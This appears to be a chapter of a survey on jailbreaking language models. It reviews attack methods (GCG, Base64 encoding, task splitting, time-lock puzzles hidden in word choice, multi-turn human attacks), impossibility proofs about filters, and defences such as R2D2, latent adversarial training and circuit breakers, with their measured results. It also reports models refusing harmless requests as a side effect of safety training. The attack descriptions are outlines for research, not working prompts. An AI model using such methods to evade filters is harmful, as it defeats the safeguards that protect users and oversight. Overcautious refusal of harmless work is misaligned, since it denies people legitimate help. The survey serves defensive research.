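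GCG mattered most for the expectation that jailbreaks would come to require too much effort, because it replaced human ingenuity with computer time. It also gave defenders an automatic attack to train against.

### The case against scale alone

In the same month, Wei and colleagues attributed jailbreaks to competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, and argued that making models larger would not remove either cause.

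Competing objectives come from what developers train a model to do, and a larger model has the same training goals. Wei and colleagues pointed to InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 inherited. Leaving out the details, that method maximises

$$\text{reward} \;-\; a\,(\text{distance from the original model}) \;+\; b\,(\text{fit to pretraining text})$$

The reward is for answers people prefer, including refusals. The other two terms, weighted by *a* and *b*, stop the model from drifting too far from what it learned in pretraining. Safety training therefore sacrifices some safety to keep the model good at predicting text. Making the network bigger doesn't change this trade-off. Wei and colleagues noted that the same principles of attack had worked on GPT-3 and GPT-4, although the prompts needed changes.

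"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" argued that scale could worsen mismatched generalisation. A larger model gains more abilities from pretraining, and each one may allow harmful requests to be phrased in a way that safety training doesn't cover. The paper's best example is Base64, a standard encoding that makes text look like random characters. GPT-3.5 couldn't reliably read requests in Base64, so 91% of its answers were unclear and only 3% were harmful. GPT-4 could read them, and it gave harmful answers to 34%.

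They concluded from this that safeguards may have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a condition they called safety-capability parity. A filter that can't read an encoding can't block a request written in it, and a human reviewer would have the same trouble. They also expected attackers to get help from the model they were attacking. In one of their attacks, GPT-4 picked out the suspicious words in a request so that the attacker could disguise them.

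Wei and colleagues tried 30 prompt methods, including controls, on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, and checked the answers by hand. The attacker had only an ordinary chat window. The best single method, a combination of several simpler ones, succeeded on 94% of requests with GPT-4. Another combination succeeded on 84% with Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had announced as less susceptible to attack. For each of the 32 requests, at least one method worked on each model. They then ran the top three methods on 317 new requests that both models refused when asked plainly. At least one of the three succeeded on 96% of these requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

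Anthropic had apparently trained Claude against harmful role-play, and every role-play attack on it failed. The training also made Claude somewhat less useful, because it refused a harmless request presented in the same role-play format. The other kinds of attack still worked.

The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is limited evidence about the effect of scale, because the two models differed in their safety training as well as in size. Not every attack worked better on GPT-4. The most popular role-play prompt worked on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 and 75% with GPT-4. Wei and colleagues also counted any answer on the topic as a success, whatever its quality, and they could only guess at what the developers' safety training contained.

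Their argument is a good reason to doubt that size alone will eliminate jailbreaks. It doesn't settle whether a larger model would be easier or harder to defend if its safety training were broadened to match, since a more capable model might also be better at recognising a disguised request. Later results are mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) lists published comparisons in which larger models resisted jailbreaks better, worse or about equally well.

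### Proofs about training and filtering

Wei and colleagues based their argument on the training methods used in 2023, which developers could change. Others tried to prove that some defences would fail however developers implemented them.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a blend of two writers, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

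$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

*P* is the probability that the model gives to a text, *P*₋ and *P*₊ are the probabilities under the bad and the good writer, and α is the bad writer's share before anyone has typed a prompt. Safety training makes α small. Wolf and colleagues assume that the bad writer behaves badly after any prompt, and that the two writers differ enough to tell apart: on average, each sentence by the bad writer provides at least β units of evidence that it came from the bad one. They prove that, unless α is exactly zero, some prompt makes the whole model behave almost as badly as the bad writer. A prompt with this many sentences is long enough:

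$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

Here ε is how close the model's average behaviour must come to the bad writer's.

In the proof, how the blend continues a text depends on how likely each writer is to have produced the text so far. The odds that it was the bad writer start at about α to 1, and each bad sentence in the prompt multiplies them by roughly *e*^β. After log(1/α)/β bad sentences the odds are even, and a few more make the bad writer nearly certain.

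Because of the logarithm, making bad behaviour much rarer lengthens the sufficient prompt only slightly. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20 for models of the Llama family. If further training made the bad behaviour a million times rarer, the sufficient prompt would grow by log(1,000,000)/β sentences, which is 2.8 sentences at β = 5 and 0.7 at β = 20. Choosing the best of 16 answers, as Anthropic did in its 2022 experiments, adds about half a sentence at β = 5.

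"Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models" tested its theory by tuning a copy of Llama 2 13B to be disagreeable and feeding the copy's sentences to the original chat model. The chat model's behaviour broke down after roughly three sentences, as the theory predicted. β, the paper's measure of how distinguishable a model's bad behaviour is from its good behaviour, was about five times as large for the chat model as for the same model before safety training. Safety training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to trigger, though the paper leaves this as a conjecture.

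The proof's weak point is its assumption that a model is a blend of two writers. Nobody can extract those writers from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used specially tuned models as stand-ins. The proof also treats the attacker's words as text that the model might have written itself, whereas a chat model learns to distinguish the user's messages from its own. Being disagreeable is also quite different from explaining how to make a weapon. Still, the theorem gives a clear reason to doubt that making harmful answers very rare is enough to eliminate jailbreaks. It gives slight support to the hope of making them harder, since jailbreaking a better-trained model takes a longer prompt.

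A developer might accept that the model will sometimes fail and put a filter around it. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) examined filters that judge the meaning of a text. Part of their argument rests on Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can always tell from a program's code whether the program will behave in some forbidden way. They acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, though virus scanners have a similar problem in practice.

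Their own theorem does apply to texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can carry out any reversible coding of its answer that a user describes, that the user may have a code the filter lacks, and that a coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden. Under these assumptions, a filter that checks only the answer has to allow everything or block everything. For instance, the reader in the library might tell the chatbot to answer "tea" if the butler is the murderer and "coffee" if he isn't. Any harmless text could be a coded secret in this way, so the filter can't separate safe answers from unsafe ones. Glukhov and colleagues agree that the strict result no longer holds if the filter also checks the user's instructions.

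They also describe an attack that such a filter would still miss. A user can split a forbidden task into harmless parts, ask for each in a separate conversation and put the answers together. No amount of extra scale or adversarial training would help much, because the model is supposed to give each of those answers. The attack only works for someone who already knows how the parts fit together, so it is more of a danger with skilled attackers than with beginners. Glukhov and colleagues concluded that developers should treat misuse as a security problem and use tools such as access controls and user monitoring.

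Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that an attacker can get a harmful prompt past a filter that reads prompts, if the filter runs much faster than the model. The proof depends on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool that lets anyone seal a message quickly but requires a fixed amount of computing to open it. The attacker seals a harmful instruction in a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the small word choices of an ordinary prompt, such as whether to write "big" or "large". The model has enough time to open the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter does not, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

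The theorem assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter is significantly faster than the model, and that innocent prompts vary enough to hide something in. Under these assumptions, there are models for which no such filter works. This makes one part of safety-capability parity precise, because a filter that uses much less computation than the model can't come with a general guarantee. The result is therefore relevant both to the hope that defence will need relatively less computation and to the hope of eliminating jailbreaks.

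But the first theorem applies only to "some models", which is a large qualification. The model in the proof looks for hidden puzzles and obeys them. Ball and colleagues call this behaviour contrived, but point out that artificial-looking weaknesses have led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum in 2016. The warning is fair, though a developer only has to filter the model it deploys. They prove a similar theorem for filters on answers, including filters that run longer than the model, but there they also choose the standard of harm to suit the proof. Neither theorem covers filters that read the model's internal signals.

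### Attacks that exist but are hard to find

The usual reply to such proofs is that an attack may exist and still be too hard to find. Passwords are useful even though a thief could in principle guess any of them. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of twenty tokens, so an attacker searching blindly could never try them all. Every one of Carlini and colleagues' puzzles had a solution, for example, but the best available search failed to solve most of them.

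The reply seems right, but it needs some reason to think that the search will stay hard. In June 2023 automatic plain-text attacks on chat models mostly failed. A month later they mostly succeeded against the open models, because someone had written a better search, largely from existing parts. Wolf and colleagues' attack needed little searching, because they could sample harmful prompts from a model tuned to misbehave.

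The computing time needed to find a jailbreak protects a model much better when each attacker has to find a new one. According to the technology site BGR's report on a talk by Matt Fredrikson, one of GCG's inventors, his team said that optimising a basic attack string over dozens of prompts could take up to 24 hours of computing. That would put off most casual users. But if the string works on many requests and several models, one person can do the computing and publish the result, and everyone else can use it until the developer blocks it.

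None of this makes eliminating jailbreaks more plausible, and Anthropic's later view that full robustness is probably impossible is broadly consistent with the proofs. A more modest hope is that jailbreaks can be made to take more effort than most attackers will put in, which no proof that jailbreaks exist can rule out. Zou and colleagues suggested attacking a model with GCG during training and teaching it to refuse, an experiment that others ran in 2024. Zou and colleagues also cited a discouraging precedent from image classification, where developers almost never used the best defences because they required more computation, reduced accuracy and protected against only a narrow range of attacks.

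## 2024: adversarial training applied to chat models

Training a chat model against GCG was slow because training constantly needs new attacks, and each one takes a long search. An attacker can adjust all the pixels of a photograph slightly at once, but tokens can't be changed gradually, so GCG has to try about 500 replacements at every step. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) needed 20 minutes on an A100 data-centre GPU to make one attack on a model with 7 billion weights.

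One shortcut is to train on a fixed list of harmful prompts instead of searching for adversarial ones. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested this in 2023 and reported no real benefit.

### R2D2: attacks that persist between updates

HarmBench is a standard set of 510 harmful requests, on which Mazeika and colleagues compared 18 attack methods and 33 models. They also used it to test a training method of their own, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). It saves time by keeping a pool of 180 attacks and improving them a little at a time as the model changes:

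1. Draw eight attacks from the pool and improve each with five GCG steps against the current model.
2. Update the model's weights on these attacks and on some ordinary conversations.
3. After every 50 updates, restart a fifth of the pool from scratch to keep the attacks varied.

Each update tries to lower the sum of three losses:

$$-\log p(\text{refusal}\mid x')\;-\;\log\big(1-p(\text{harmful opening}\mid x')\big)\;-\;\log p(\text{good answer}\mid x_0)$$

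Here *x*′ is an attacked prompt and *x*₀ an ordinary one. The first term falls as a refusal becomes more likely, and the second falls as the model becomes less likely to begin the harmful answer that GCG targets. The third term keeps the model good at conversation. Because an attacker can send a chat model any text, Mazeika and colleagues describe their training as restricting what the model may output, rather than keeping its answer the same when the input changes slightly.

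The 500 updates took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Running a full 20-minute search for each of the eight attacks in every update would have taken over 1,300 GPU-hours.

Mazeika and colleagues compared R2D2 with Zephyr, a chat model built on the same base, Mistral 7B. On HarmBench's 200 standard requests, GCG succeeded 90.5% of the time with Zephyr and never with R2D2. The success rate of jailbreaks written by people fell from 83.4% to 5.2%. But an attack called TAP, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request in plain language, succeeded on 76.5% of requests with R2D2, only slightly fewer than the 83% with Zephyr.

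Zephyr is also a very easy model to improve on. Its developers had trained it to be helpful and not to refuse, and it complied with 83% of the requests without any attack. Llama 2-7B-Chat, which had been through several rounds of training on attacks written by people, is a fairer comparison. GCG succeeded against it on 34.5% of requests and TAP on 5.5%. R2D2 was therefore far better than Llama 2 at resisting GCG, the attack used in its training, but far worse at resisting TAP, which uses ordinary language. Mazeika and colleagues suggested that training may need to include several quite different attacks.

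The model trained with R2D2 was also less useful. It scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, against 6.5 for Mistral's own chat model. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, chatted with it and found that it refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when asked politely whether it could tell one. Most of the harmful requests in its training were commands, and it had apparently learned to refuse commands. It also complied with politely worded harmful requests.

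Xhonneux and colleagues concluded that R2D2 could not answer questions well and resist attacks at the same time. It resisted attacks when prompts included the chat template, the hidden markers that separate a user's message from the model's answer, but it answered questions well only without the template. Common tests of knowledge had not revealed this because they usually leave the template out.

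### Attack success across model sizes

HarmBench also included the largest comparison of model sizes up to then. The table shows the percentage of the 200 standard requests on which each of three attacks succeeded. PAIR uses a second language model to revise the request after each failure, and AutoDAN creates new jailbreaks by combining and altering ones that people wrote.

| Model family | Billions of weights | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN |
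|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 7 / 13 / 70 | 34.5 / 28.0 / 36.0 | 7.5 / 15.0 / 7.5 | 0.5 / 0 / 1.0 |
| Vicuna | 7 / 13 | 90.0 / 87.0 | 65.5 / 59.0 | 89.5 / 82.5 |
| Baichuan 2 | 7 / 13 | 80.5 / 87.0 | 38.0 / 66.0 | 74.5 / 89.4 |
| Qwen | 7 / 14 / 72 | 79.5 / 83.5 / not run | 58.0 / 51.5 / 54.5 | 62.5 / 64.5 / 31.5 |

Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness across six model families. Their judge counted any clear attempt at the harmful task as a successful attack, even an incompetent one, so that a small model would not look safe because it was bad at the task. For copyrighted text, which the table leaves out, the judge counted an attack as successful only if the model produced the actual text. The largest models did so more often, probably because smaller ones couldn't.

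How a developer trained the model evidently affected attack success far more than a tenfold difference in size. The Vicuna models in this test were Llama 2 models with different chat training, yet AutoDAN succeeded on 89.5% of requests with the smaller Vicuna and 0.5% with the Llama 2 Chat model of the same size.

This is good evidence against the hope that size alone would help. It is weaker evidence about size combined with adversarial training, which had seemed to work for image classifiers and in Anthropic's 2022 experiments. Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to only one model, with 7 billion weights. The Llama 2 Chat models were all trained on human attacks and still showed no trend with size, but they are only three models from one family.

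### Searching among embeddings

A language model first looks up an embedding for each token, a long list of numbers representing it. Anyone with access to the model's internals can change these numbers slightly, just as one can change the pixels of an image. The altered embeddings usually match no real token, so an attacker can't type them into a chat window. Xhonneux and colleagues asked whether training a model against these embedding attacks would also protect it against typed ones.

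CAT adjusts a harmful prompt's embeddings ten times in the direction that makes a harmful answer more likely, keeping each embedding within a small distance of its original value. It then trains the model on the altered embeddings with nearly the same three losses as R2D2. A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary conversations for training. It trains the model to prefer the refusal to the harmful answer by a fixed margin, measured against the original model's preferences, which discourages the model from refusing everything.

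How much computation this saves depends a lot on how one counts it. Every row of the table except the last gives the number of passes, meaning single forward or backward runs of the model.

| What is counted | R2D2 | Search inside the model | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes per attack in training | 2,570 | 20 | 128.5 times |
| Passes in the whole run, as Xhonneux and colleagues give them | 165.6 million | CAT 234,000; CAPO 552,960 | 708 and 299 times |
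| Passes spent on the search, worked out from each method's stated settings | 10.3 million | CAT 998,400; CAPO 460,800 | 10 and 22 times |
| GPU-hours, for latent adversarial training | – | – | about 36 times |

The first row is the most reliable. The totals in the second row don't follow from the settings printed beside them, and they assume a much longer R2D2 run than the one in HarmBench. The third row multiplies the number of updates by the attacks per update and the passes per attack, using HarmBench's settings for R2D2. The last row comes from *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which also counts passes and reports a saving of over 700 times. Passes overstate the time saved because a chip can test many of GCG's candidates in parallel. A saving of between ten and a few hundred times seems fair,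 and even a tenfold saving would let a university laboratory do adversarial training.

The protection carried over to typed attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models with 2 to 7 billion weights and tested them on 40 HarmBench requests. PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests against Zephyr trained with CAT, compared with 40% against Zephyr trained with R2D2. Phi-3-mini, a small model, resisted every attack they ran on it after training with CAPO. Training Gemma, another small model, in the same way but without the attacks brought no improvement, so the improvement came from the attacks. But PAIR still succeeded often against two of the models trained with CAT, and 40 requests is a small test.

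Letting the training attack move the embeddings further made the models more robust but worse at a general knowledge exam, and at the extreme it produced a model that resisted attacks well but was useless for anything else. CAT and CAPO still refused far fewer harmless commands than R2D2. Researchers were still working on this approach in 2026, and *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) again justifies it by the amount of computation needed to search through text.

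### Attacks on deeper layers

An attack can also change the numbers deeper inside the model. After the embeddings, a language model processes its input in dozens of layers, and the later ones represent more abstract features of the text. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, hoped that attacks on these layers would trigger bad behaviour that nobody had yet found a prompt for. The training objective is

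$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where *f* stands for the layers before the attack and *g* for the layers after it. This is Mądry and colleagues' formula with the change δ moved from the input to the middle of the network. Some of the internal states it produces could never arise from any real prompt, so the model practises on a wider range of problems than it will ever meet.

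Latent adversarial training gave promising results for images and modest ones for text. It improved an image classifier 68% more than standard adversarial training did, on a measure that combines ordinary accuracy with robustness to unfamiliar attacks. On Redwood Research's task of spotting injuries in stories, its advantage over training on embeddings was about 1%. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, but they planted hidden triggers in a chat model and tried to train them away. Latent training did better than embedding training with one dataset and worse with another, and some runs of both methods strengthened a trigger.

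Four months later, Sheshadri and colleagues trained models against an attack that pushes the model towards a particular harmful answer instead of just away from the right one. They attacked four layers at once, along with the embeddings. On Llama 3 8B, GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% to 3.9% with extra refusal training alone, and to 0.9% when they added the internal attacks. PAIR's success rate rose from 8.9% to 14.3% with refusal training alone, but fell to 3.3% when they added the attacks. The full method used nine times as many passes as refusal training alone.

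Accuracy on the knowledge exam fell only slightly, from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues warned that their judge sometimes counted harmless answers as successful attacks, so the true success rates may have been even lower. They found the model relatively hard to jailbreak by hand but still succeeded, for instance by presenting a harmful question as schoolwork.

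### Circuit breakers

In June 2024 Andy Zou, first author on the GCG paper, and colleagues published *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan et al., 2024), which described a defence that uses no attacks in training. They argued that there are endless ways to ask for a harmful answer, but that the model has to represent the answer internally each time. They therefore trained the model to become incoherent as soon as it starts to produce a harmful answer.

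The method uses two collections of text. One contains harmful answers, often without the request that led to them, and the other contains ordinary conversations and refusals. A frozen copy of the original model reads the same text as the model in training, and the loss compares their internal states:

$$c_s\,\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{old}}(x_s),\,h_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big)\;+\;c_r\,\big\|h_{\text{old}}(x_r)-h_{\text{new}}(x_r)\big\|$$

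The *h* terms are the internal states of the old and new models, *x*ₛ is a harmful text and *x*ᵣ an ordinary one. The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore makes the new model's state on harmful text unrelated to the old model's state, which led to the answer. The second keeps the new model's states on ordinary text where they were. The weights *c*ₛ and *c*ᵣ change during training to shift the emphasis from disrupting harmful states to preserving ordinary ones. Training takes 150 updates, or 20 minutes on one A100, which is less than a three-hundredth of R2D2's GPU-hours.

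Zou and colleagues also tested R2D2, so the table compares the two defences on the same attacks. The attack rows show the percentage of requests that succeeded.

| | Mistral 7B chat model | R2D2 | Mistral with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 |
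| Attack on the embeddings | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 |
| MT-Bench score (out of 10) | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |
| Harmless requests refused | 2.0 | 10.6 | 3.4 |

R2D2 was slightly better than circuit breakers against GCG, the attack it was trained on, and much worse against nearly everything else. Circuit breakers also reduced usefulness very little by these measures. R2D2 looks worse here than in HarmBench because the same Mistral chat model scored 7.6 on MT-Bench here and 6.5 in HarmBench. R2D2's loss was about 21% if measured from 7.6 and about 8% if measured from 6.5.

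On Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers cut the average success rate of attacks from 38.1% to 3.8%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's best model at the time, refused 20.6% of the same requests. A version called Cygnet, which combined circuit breakers with other methods of controlling internal states, withstood every text attack. Only the attack on its embeddings succeeded, with a success rate of 7.9%.

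Coverage is still a problem for this method, because it depends on a good sample of harms, though no longer on a good sample of attacks. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, the protection was strong within that category and weaker outside it, especially for narrow categories such as cybercrime. They also used some stored attacks to choose the training settings, and they limited their claims to conversations with a single request.

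### The tests that followed

The embedding result attracted attention first. An attacker who can change the embeddings without limit can put the model into almost any state, so researchers expected such an attack to succeed every time. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) suspected that the search had been too weak, and tested this within about a month in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. Schwinn had also worked on CAT. Two simple changes to the search raised its success rate to over 50% on both models with circuit breakers. When they also sampled up to 20 answers per request and counted the request as broken if any answer was harmful, the rate was 100%.

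This test is less damaging than its success rate suggests, because the same attack also succeeded every time on three other models, and Schwinn and Geisler call the threat model unrealistic for closed models, whose users can only type. The threat model matters for open-weight models, but anyone who has the weights can also attack them in other ways. The result mainly shows that the original test was too easy, as with the image defence that Xie and Yuille had retested.

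A test in August 2024 is harder to dismiss because the attackers could only chat with the models. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced human attackers for *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* and gave them 240 HarmBench requests. They tested four defences, all built on Llama 3 8B: circuit breakers, Cygnet, the latent adversarial training of Sheshadri and colleagues, and DERTA, which teaches a model to break off and refuse partway through a harmful answer. Each attacker had up to 30 minutes per request, with no other limit on the length of the conversation. Up to three people tried each request, and human reviewers and then GPT-4o checked the successes.

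| Defence | Earlier or automated attacks | Later attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers on Mistral 7B | 15.7% (original embedding attack) | 100% (stronger embedding attack) |
| Circuit breakers on Llama 3 8B | 9.6% (original embedding attack) | 100% (stronger embedding attack) |
| Cygnet | 0% (automated text attacks) | 70.4% (people, over several turns) |
| Circuit breakers, latent training and DERTA on Llama 3 8B | Six automated attacks combined | 19.6 to 65.4 points higher (people, over several turns) |

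Human attackers did better than all six automated attacks combined, even though two of those attacks used the model's weights. Automated scores were also a poor guide to which defence was stronger. Cygnet scored better than plain circuit breakers against automated attacks, but people broke it more often.

Li and colleagues caution against treating these figures as a direct comparison of human and automated attackers. The automated attacks sent a single message, while the people could take many turns, and about 92% of their successes on HarmBench took more than one turn. No group of people was limited to one message, so the experiment can't separate human skill from the advantage of a longer conversation. Cygnet's 0% came from its developers' own tests, which used a somewhat different set-up. Human attackers cost far more than automated ones, so a comparison at equal cost might give a different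 result.

Even so, these defences had not eliminated jailbreaks. The time a successful attack took is a more useful measure of whether they made jailbreaks difficult. Average times ranged from 12.6 to 17.3 minutes across the four defences. Including time spent on failed attempts would raise these figures somewhat, but the effort would still be a small obstacle for a skilled attacker who wants only one or two answers. Attackers had more trouble recovering biological knowledge from a model trained to forget it, even with no time limit. Li and colleagues suspected that their attackers lacked the necessary expertise, which suggests that ignorance of the subject can be a barrier.

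Gray Swan AI, the company where Zou and several co-authors worked, built circuit breakers into its Cygnet model and offered it through an online interface. This is the clearest known case of a developer adopting one of the 2024 methods. Large developers publish few details of their safety training, so some may well use related techniques without saying so.

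## 2024 to 2026: controlled experiments on model size, attack compute and defence compute

Tests of the 2024 defences mostly compared a trained model with an untrained one of the same size, under attacks with fixed settings. Such tests can't show whether defenders need less computation relative to attackers as models grow. Answering that requires a single experiment that varies model size, the computation used to find attacks (attack compute) and the computation used for adversarial training (defence compute). Howe and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation, ran such an experiment. They posted a first version of their paper in July 2024 and presented a much expanded one at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025.

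### Models, tasks and attacks

The experiments use two families of open language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Pythia comes in ten sizes, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights in the form used here. Its developers trained every size on the same 300 billion tokens, so the models differ mainly in size, apart from chance variation. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 is newer and far stronger, and Howe and colleagues used sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion weights.

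Most of the models in the study are classifiers, not chatbots. To make each classifier, Howe and colleagues replaced the part of a language model that predicts the next token with one that picks between two labels, then trained the result on 20,000 examples of a task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before any attack. In the last row, a correct answer is a refusal.

| Task | What the model decides | Pythia, smallest / largest | Qwen2.5, smallest / largest |
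|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Is this email spam? | 98.0 / 99.0 | 99.5 / 99.5 |
| IMDB | Is this film review positive? | 86.1 / 95.5 | 95.0 / 96.5 |
| Helpful | Which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful? | 60.9 / 60.9 | 67.0 / 71.0 |
| Harmless | Which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless? | 59.4 / 68.8 | 66.8 / 71.0 |
| PasswordMatch | Are these two passwords the same? | 99.5 / 99.5 | not run |
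| WordLength | Which of these two words is longer? | 87.6 / 96.0 | not run |
| StrongREJECT | Should I answer this harmful request? | not run | 55.6 / 98.1 |

It is easy to tell when an attack on a classifier has worked. Adding a few odd words to the end of an email doesn't change whether it is spam, so the attack succeeds if the model labelled the email correctly before the change and incorrectly after it. No other model has to judge whether an answer was harmful. Even tiny models can do most of these classification tasks well. Attacks on refusal are harder to measure in small models, because these models answer many harmful requests without any attack. The smallest Qwen2.5 model answered almost half of them, and only the three largest refused more than 90%.

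Because the study attacked two-label classifiers, its results concern jailbreaks only indirectly. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot wants a long and accurate answer, whereas an attack on a classifier only has to flip the label. All the attacks in the study also add a short string to the original text without changing the rest, so none of them resembles rephrasing a request or inventing a story around it. The results apply more directly to the classifiers that developers use to filter a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

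RandomToken, the simplest of the three attacks, tries random strings of ten tokens until one works or the budget runs out. GCG, the search from 2023 that uses the model's weights, optimises ten tokens. Howe and colleagues ran it separately on each example, which makes it stronger than a search for one string that works on many. BEAST needs no access to the weights. It builds a 25-token string one token at a time, keeping the seven most promising partial strings at each step.

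### Size without adversarial training

Howe and colleagues first tested classifiers that had not been trained on attacks. When the task was classifying film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference when the task was comparing word lengths. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam or, as far as the results clearly show, on helpfulness.

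Some of this irregularity is due to chance. For their first version, the researchers took several snapshots of the same Pythia model from the last 3% of its pretraining, turned each into a classifier and attacked it. The snapshots were nearly identical, yet their robustness differed a lot. These chance differences could outweigh the effect of doubling the model's size, and sometimes of increasing it tenfold. A comparison of two or three models, such as Anthropic's three sizes in 2022, is therefore weak evidence about the effect of size unless the differences are very large.

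Robustness also shows no consistent relationship with size in models that score text instead of labelling it. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three reward models, which rate how good a chatbot's answer is. The model with 3 billion weights was generally harder to fool than those with 1 and 8 billion, but an attack that inserts sentences worked better the larger the model was.

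The refusal task was the exception, with each larger Qwen2.5 model resisting GCG better than the one before. These chat models had already been through their developer's safety training, and Howe and colleagues think the larger ones had learned more from it. That would fit the results for image classifiers, where size helped most when combined with training on attacks. Their explanation is hard to check because much less is public about how Qwen2.5 was made than about how Pythia was.

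### What more attack compute buys

The attacker's side of the experiment is much tidier. If *p* is the attack success rate and κ the attack compute, the results roughly follow

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = c\,\kappa^{a}$$

The left side is the odds of success, and *c* and *a* are constants fitted for each model, task and attack. If *a* is 1, doubling the attack compute doubles the odds, which raises the success rate from 1% to about 2%, or from 50% to 67%. The curve has no point at which the attack suddenly stops improving, so a developer who measures 1% success under a short attack should expect a longer attack to succeed more often.

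Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that attack success on chat models also grew in a regular way with the number of answers sampled. The growth was slow and polynomial without adversarial text injected into the prompt, and exponential with it.

Whether larger models are harder to attack depends on how attack compute is measured. Larger models always take more arithmetic operations to attack, because each of the three attacks runs the model many times and a larger model uses more operations per run. To remove this effect, Howe and colleagues also express attack compute as a share of the compute used to pretrain the same model. For Pythia, this is equivalent to counting attack steps, since the compute for pretraining and for a single step both grow in proportion to model size. By this measure, larger Pythia models still took more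 steps to break, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number. Extra attack compute also usually helped less against larger models, although with BEAST on the spam task it helped more.

### What adversarial training buys

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 examples with GCG, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the ordinary data. Once the pool was large enough, 800 of the 1,000 came from it, and recent attacks and those the model handled worst were more likely to be chosen. They lengthened the search from 8 steps to 64 over the course of training, because a search of fixed length rarely succeeds against a model that has been through several rounds. The main tests used 128 steps, a stronger attack than the models had trained on.

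Five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or rose slightly, whereas image classifiers had lost a good deal of accuracy from the same kind of training. It may be easier for a model to be both accurate and robust on two-label tasks with long texts.

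On the spam task, an attacker who used a millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining compute on an email succeeded 50% of the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. For the largest Pythia model, a millionth of pretraining compute is about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, or a few minutes on one data-centre GPU. The adversarial training used ten times as much, so both the attack and the defence took little compute.

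Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given attack success rate. They still used more computation in total because each round required more. Which difference matters more depends on where the attacks come from. If a computer search generates them, the defender pays for the computation. If paid human attackers write them, a model that learns from fewer examples could save the developer a lot of money.

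Models of all sizes improved at about the same rate during training, so the larger models that started with an advantage kept it but didn't extend it.

### Attacks outside the training

Developers rarely know in advance which attack they will face, so Howe and colleagues also tested the models on attacks they had not been trained against. Training against GCG protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack. In a harder test, models trained against RandomToken were attacked with GCG. GCG's success rate against the small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, while larger models benefited less from the training.

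In the first version, this last result was reversed, and protection carried over from random strings to GCG only in the larger models. The researchers suggested that large models had learned a general rule, such as ignoring the last ten tokens if they look suspicious. They now suspect that small models relied on crude cues, which training on even random strings can correct, and that large models need training on more sophisticated attacks. Both explanations seem plausible even though they account for opposite results, so explanations of this kind don't deserve much weight.

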